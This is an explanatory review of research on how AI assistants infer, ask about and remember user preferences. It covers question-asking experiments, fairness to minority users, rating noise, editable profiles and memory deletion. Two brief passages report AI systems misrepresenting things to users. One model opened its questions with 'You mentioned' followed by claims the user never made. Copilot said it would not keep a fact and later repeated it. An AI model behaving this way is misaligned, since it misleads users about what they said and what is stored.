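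| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with an instruction | 5 | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama with reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Average preferences | 0 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

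CAPE beat reinforcement learning by 12 points. A baseline that assumed everyone has average preferences beat reinforcement learning by 7 points without asking anything, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points. In this test, good base rates mattered more than questions, and a model that asked questions without using base rates did worst.

Reinforcement learning did poorly partly because one reward at the end doesn't show which of the five questions helped. The trained model settled on a fixed list of questions. In one medical task, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions. One of them, a violin maker, wanted the answer to point out patterns and let him go at his own pace. The model asked about neither, and he had no preference on four of the five things it did ask about. When two users gave different replies, CAPE changed its next question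 in 39% to 62% of cases, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model.

Yet CAPE's choice of questions mattered surprisingly little, and its advantage comes mainly from what it infers from each reply. Choosing questions at random scored within 0.01 of the best method on a five-point scale in every subject. The published results used information gain only for common sense. For the other three subjects, the researchers used methods that favour asking about whichever preference is most uncertain.

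Those inferences may be easier to make about simulated users than about real people, who are less consistent. Language models wrote the PrefDisco users and their preferences, so CAPE may have learned which traits language models tend to combine. Simulated users can also hide a system's faults. In another experiment, a model trained with more talkative simulated users began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never said, and the users went along with it.

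A predicted reply is still an inference, however many questions came before it. An assistant that stored the 74% chance as "likes stories" would make the same mistake as with "User is vegan". Bose and colleagues warn that the correlations could carry social biases. They recommend telling users when an answer rests on inferred preferences and letting them correct those preferences.

### Who loses when the system guesses

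Someone who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree hasn't said what kind of tree, and may not care enough to answer a question about it. Park, Donahue and Raghavan use this example in *When to Ask a Question* (2026) to introduce a mathematical model of when an assistant should ask rather than guess.

In the model, each user has n preferences that can go one of two ways, and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Individuals depart from their group's taste on each preference with a small probability. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, getting B of them wrong. The user's benefit is:

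benefit = n − k − B

A question therefore counts as much against the assistant as a wrong guess. Suppose each traveller to a city has ten preferences. Of these travellers, 90% belong to a group that likes museums and 10% to a group that likes cafés. Each traveller differs from their group on an average of 5% of preferences. The assistant can guess that everyone likes museums, or it can ask one question and guess the other nine preferences from the reply.

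| Policy | Benefit for a museum lover | Benefit for a café lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Ask one question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Asking nothing is better on average, even though one question would greatly improve the result for café lovers and make it only slightly worse for museum lovers. If the two groups were the same size, the average benefit of asking nothing would be only 5, and the question would clearly be worth asking. An assistant designed to maximize average benefit can therefore neglect a group because it is small.

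To give more weight to people who fare badly, Park and colleagues use a standard formula from economics:

welfare = average of benefit^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As γ rises, low benefits count for more, which at first can make it best to ask more questions. It can also make it best to offer a mix of guesses, such as some museums and some cafés, so that nobody gets an entirely wrong answer. At extreme values of γ, the best number of questions falls again, because someone with unusual tastes might still find every guess wrong, while the questions reduce everyone's benefit.

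The researchers also tried the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and applying a penalty of 0.3 per question. Asking about four kinds was best on average. The best number rose to nine when γ was 5 and to all ten when γ was 10. With γ at 0, asking didn't help until the third question, which fits Boutilier's point that some questions are worthless when asked alone.

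The sushi data give little support for asking about everything, though. Each person likes exactly two of the ten kinds, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "no" for all ten would be right about eight for everyone, a benefit of 8. Asking about all ten gives everyone a benefit of 7. The result therefore depends on the researchers' rule that the assistant always makes the most likely guess about each kind.

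Restaurant suggestions raise the same problem as the museums. If 3% of users are vegan, asking each new user whether they are vegan is worth only 0.03 by the earlier calculation, less than the burden of almost any question. An assistant that went by the average would never ask, and vegans would have to mention it themselves every time they started without a history.

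## How people respond to questions and to seeing what was inferred about them

A user's answer to even a well-chosen question is only evidence of what they want. People answer the same question differently on different days, and the way an assistant asks can change the answer.

### How steady people's answers are

*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated the same films three times, in varying order. Two ratings that one person gave the same film typically differed by 0.6 to 0.8 stars. In *Rate it again* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues proposed using second ratings to filter out this noise.

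The film site MovieLens has a larger record. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found 1,444 cases in which a member had rated a film twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings were identical in only 49% of cases, but members rate in half stars, so even a small change counts as a difference, and the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.86. Some people's tastes will have changed in three years, but time isn't the only cause, since about a third of the repeated choices in the 87-person study changed within three days.

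This noise should matter less for facts than for tastes. If an assistant asks the woman with the lasagne whether she eats fish, her reply should be the same next week, but her reply about how much detail she likes in an answer might change.

People often have no existing preference to report. Someone who has never thought about how long an answer should be has to form a view when the assistant asks, and whatever is on the screen at that moment can shape it. A well-documented example is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number they saw first. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Cosley and colleagues (2003) and Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in which showing people a prediction of their rating moved their actual rating towards it.

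An assistant that asks "You like spicy food, so shall I include some hot dishes?" runs the same risk. If the user agrees because of the suggestion, the assistant will count its own guess as confirmed. Asking "How hot do you like your food?" avoids this.

The effort of answering also affects the answers people give. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports a randomized trial in which a music platform made half its users listen to a song for longer before they could "like" or "super-like" it. The number of dislikes rose. Because those users were chosen at random, the increase presumably came from the change to the interface rather than from a difference in taste.

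### Why people check less after a question

Questions can also affect how people treat the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people. Each person worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as buying earbuds, finding a flat or arranging a group dinner. Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference left open.

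For half of the participants, the assistant first asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. For the other half, it answered immediately and chose at random wherever a preference was open. In one scenario, which was about fitting a smart lock within a week, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty answer would respect the user's choice but recommend an arrangement that took two weeks.

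Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. In the group that answered questions, one violation was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted the answer unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted the answer unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
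| Accepted the answer unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Cohen's d measures effect size by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread among individuals. It was 0.38 for accepting answers and 0.54 for reading time, effects that researchers usually call small to medium.

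The questions made people more likely to accept any answer, but no worse at telling good answers from bad ones. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 with them. If 10 out of 100 answers broke a requirement, people would accept about 55 good and 4 faulty answers without questions, and about 68 good and 5 faulty ones with them. The extra faulty answer is a fair trade-off when someone is buying earbuds that can be returned, but not when a single mistake is expensive.

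Some of the extra acceptance was also justified, because the answers suited people better. The share of answers that people asked to change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%.

The increase in accepted faulty answers is harder to justify. Participants accepted 60% of the answers when the violation was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in a part it had not asked about, which is close to the 39% in the group without questions. They also pointed out the violation less often when the assistant had asked about that part (23% against 37%).

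Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or they may see that a paragraph follows their own choice and read it less critically. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant both asked the questions and used the replies. Adding a group that receives answers fitted to its preferences without being asked any questions could separate them.

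Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who measured only trust could miss the change in behaviour. After the researchers explained the violations, participants said that in 84 cases they had suspected something without identifying the problem. They had still accepted the faulty paragraph in 90% of those cases, about as often as when they had noticed nothing.

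Participants didn't have to live with the results, and people might read more carefully before spending their own money. But the requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, which made violations easier to find than in ordinary use. People may miss errors far more often when they have to open a source to find them. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and one found a factual error.

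The same thing could happen with the trip to Lisbon. The woman wants a restaurant that is open on a Monday, and the assistant asks whether she eats fish. She says yes and gets a list full of seafood restaurants. Because the list reflects her answer, she may not notice that two of them are closed on Mondays.

### Putting a preference model into words

Instead of asking an open question, an assistant can show users what it has inferred and let them correct it. This is easy with a note in plain English but harder with a list of numbers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, developed a way to translate between the two. For films, it works as follows:

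1. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each film in 100 pairs.
2. It condenses the reasons into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth, humour and intensity of action.
3. It judges which of two films has more of each quality, for many pairs, and software turns the judgements into scores.
4. The software finds the pattern in the films' numerical descriptions that best matches each score.
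5. From a person's choices, it estimates how much that person cares about each quality.

In the experiment, 449 people made 20 choices between films, and another 450 chose between actions in 20 moral dilemmas. A third of each group only made choices. The rest also saw three statements after each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". Some could keep or remove each statement, while others could move it along a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

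An edit shifts the model's estimate but does not replace it. The software averages a person's edits into a second profile, θ̄, and then looks for the weights, θ, that make this sum as small as possible:

mismatch with the choices + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The second term discourages large weights, and the third pulls the result towards the edits, with a strength set by the constant μ. As a simplified example with one quality, suppose someone's choices suggest a weight of 2 for action and their edits suggest 0. The result is 1 if the choices and the edits count equally, and about 1.8 if the edits count a tenth as much.

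The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the model's accuracy in predicting choices it had not seen. The researchers calculated the effect of edits twice, once with the settings used during the experiment and once with settings they tuned afterwards on other participants' data.

| Step | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named qualities instead of ten random patterns | +8.1 | +6.8 |
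| Keeping or removing statements, tuned settings | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choosing among five levels, tuned settings | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Keeping or removing statements, original settings | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Choosing among five levels, original settings | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The named qualities produced the biggest gain, before any edits. Edits produced a smaller gain that depended on the settings. The last row and both small film figures for keeping or removing are indistinguishable from zero. Edits helped most after only a few choices, so they may be most useful near a cold start.

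Participants then compared a profile that used their edits with one that didn't. They preferred the edited profile in every version, more than twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas. But the film profiles they saw used the original settings, and with those settings the edits had barely improved the predictions.

Those participants may have liked the profile because it repeated what they had just said. But they also rated its prediction of a further choice as more accurate, so their edits may have added something that 20 choices don't show. One level of the scale was also already highlighted, which could anchor replies as a displayed rating does. Whatever the reason, a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

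### Which inferences people accept

Showing people an inference also reveals whether they want the system to make it. Monteiro and colleagues had their 18 ChatGPT users rate 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their chats. Each participant picked six that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining inference from each of six categories.

Participants mostly reacted with curiosity rather than distress. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was 4.8 for inferences that were neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected, and 1.7 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. When an inference surprised people, they worried about how the system had reached it and what else it might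 conclude.

Of the inferences that made people uncomfortable, 22 were wrong and 15 were right. The right ones included a participant's unpublished research plans and a legal matter related to gender identity. Some accurate inferences also seemed pointless. One participant agreed with the tool's conclusion about how she planned things but couldn't see why a system would need that information.

Comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference and on what it was about.

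| Who would use it | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Advertisers | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Other companies' tools that act for the user | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and let some expire when a task was over. Several wanted to approve any transfer to another company. A single switch that turns memory off meets none of these requests well.

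The results suggest that people accept inferences about taste more readily than other kinds, as long as the inferences are right and the assistant does not disclose them. However, the participants were mostly daily users, and people willing to upload their chat history to a research tool may be more relaxed about privacy than others.

People differ in how involved they want to be. In Guo and colleagues' interviews with users of AI companions, one participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another wanted to be able to mark stored memories as wrong or out of date, but did not ask to be consulted each time.

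According to *What should AI forget?* (2026), people thought less of a chatbot with memory when they couldn't see what it remembered, and more of it when they could. Like the preference for edited film profiles, this finding shows how people feel, not whether the memories are correct.

### How often people use controls, and whether they work

An editable profile helps only if people edit it, and users of recommender systems seldom use the controls they already have. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines data on about 7,600 users. Of these, 60% had reported fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and 96% fewer than one in 100. The reporting options took several taps to reach, and skipping a video was easier.

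The controls are also crude. In *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), one person watched horror during the day but hated seeing it recommended at night, and a "not interested" button can't be set to apply only at night.

When people do use the controls, the effect can be small. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data about their use of YouTube. Mozilla estimated how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented:

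| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 39.3% of participants in the accompanying survey saw no change after using the controls, while 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped. According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable design choice, but someone who clicks "not interested" under a medical video may well expect fewer medical videos. The audit includes examples from 2021, so YouTube's controls may work differently now.

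Assistants let users read, edit and delete saved notes, and OpenAI's help pages told users in early 2026 that they were "in control". But that control comes mostly after the assistant has saved a note, since Zaman and Hoque found that users had requested fewer than 5% of the memory updates in their study.

Deleting a note may not remove the information either. In one example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a user asks ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it reappears in the next exchange. In another, a fact disappears from Copilot's saved memories and Copilot says it won't keep it, but then mentions the fact again because it is still in the chat history. These single examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

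The information can survive even when the user deletes the original message. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they live in Paris and later asks for weekend ideas. The assistant's suggestions will be in or near Paris, so they still reveal the city after the first message has gone. Ohrimenko therefore defines everything that depends on a message m as:

Dep(m) = m, plus Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that the model wrote with m in its prompt

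The definition also covers replies the model wrote with those replies in its prompt, and so on. To be sure of removing the fact, the software must delete or hide the whole set. If every prompt includes the full conversation, the set is everything after the first mention. Ohrimenko's system limits the loss by putting only the most relevant earlier messages into each prompt and recording which ones it used.

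Correcting a mistaken inference can be safer than deleting it, because the assistant may infer a deleted preference again from the old chats. If the assistant saves "User eats everything" as something the user said, it has a reason not to make the same inference again.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that uses a similar rule. Instagram shows people a list of interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove entries. The system stores these edits separately from its inferences, and later inferences can't override them. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate.

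After a recommender stores a user's edit, it still has to act on it. If someone adds painting to their interests, the system may have no painting videos ready for them. Meta tested how parts of its system helped by removing them in turn for randomly chosen users. The share of new interests that led to a matching video the same day fell by 13.7 percentage points without a dedicated search for such videos. Reserved places near the top of the feed accounted for another 11.1 points, and a temporary boost in the ranking for 8.7. An assistant would likewise have to apply a correction wherever it uses the old belief, including in searches and summaries.

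### Asking, showing or inferring silently

Silent inference takes no effort from the user, so asking questions or showing users what was inferred should improve accuracy enough to justify the effort. Asking may not, because people are often poor judges of what they will enjoy. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from a description of the event. Collaborative filtering also relies on strangers' reactions, but uses many of them.

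The MovieLens study directly compared asking people what they would like with inferring it. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site's homepage asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues compared 551 of these guesses with the ratings the same members later gave. They also built a recommender that combined several prediction methods.

| Prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
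|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined recommender | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The combined recommender's squared error fell by 26% when its inputs also included members' guesses of how they would rate a film they hadn't seen. The guesses may have helped because members had seen a trailer or heard about the film from a friend, which a rating history doesn't record. Making a guess could also have pulled the later rating toward it, but this can't explain the whole result. For 238 films that members had rated long before and then reported as unseen, the guesses still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings.

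The advantage has limits. On those 238 films, mostly popular titles rated by very active members, the recommenders did at least as well as the members. The difference in how well the member and the combined recommender ordered films could also be due to chance. Guesses about other films did not replace a guess about the film in question, which suggests that an assistant should ask about the decision at hand rather than about taste in general.

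But hardly anyone answered. MovieLens showed the question three million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the prompts produced a guess, so even if each guess reduced the error by 26%, the average error across all prompts would fall by only about a quarter of one percent. An assistant will probably get more replies, because it asks in the middle of a conversation about something the user wants.

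When an inference is right, showing it takes less of the user's effort than asking a question, because the user can read it and move on. When it is wrong, the user has to notice and correct it, and the figures for recommender controls suggest that many won't. An assistant could make correction more likely by showing the inference next to the results it affects instead of on a settings page. For example, it could write "I've left out seafood restaurants because I think you're vegan" above a list of Lisbon restaurants.

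Asking people questions and showing them what was inferred can also falsely reassure them. People check less after answering questions. They may like a profile better after editing it, even if it is no more accurate, and after deleting a note they may believe the information is gone when the assistant can still use it. Silent inference doesn't give users the impression that they were consulted, but it gives them nothing to correct, so a wrong guess can last much longer.

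If the assistant is seriously unsure whether she eats fish, a short question is still the best choice for the Lisbon list. The assistant should then check the list against her other requirements, especially those closely related to the question, because she is less likely to check them herself after being asked. For a minor guess, such as whether she prefers a terrace, stating the assumption is enough.
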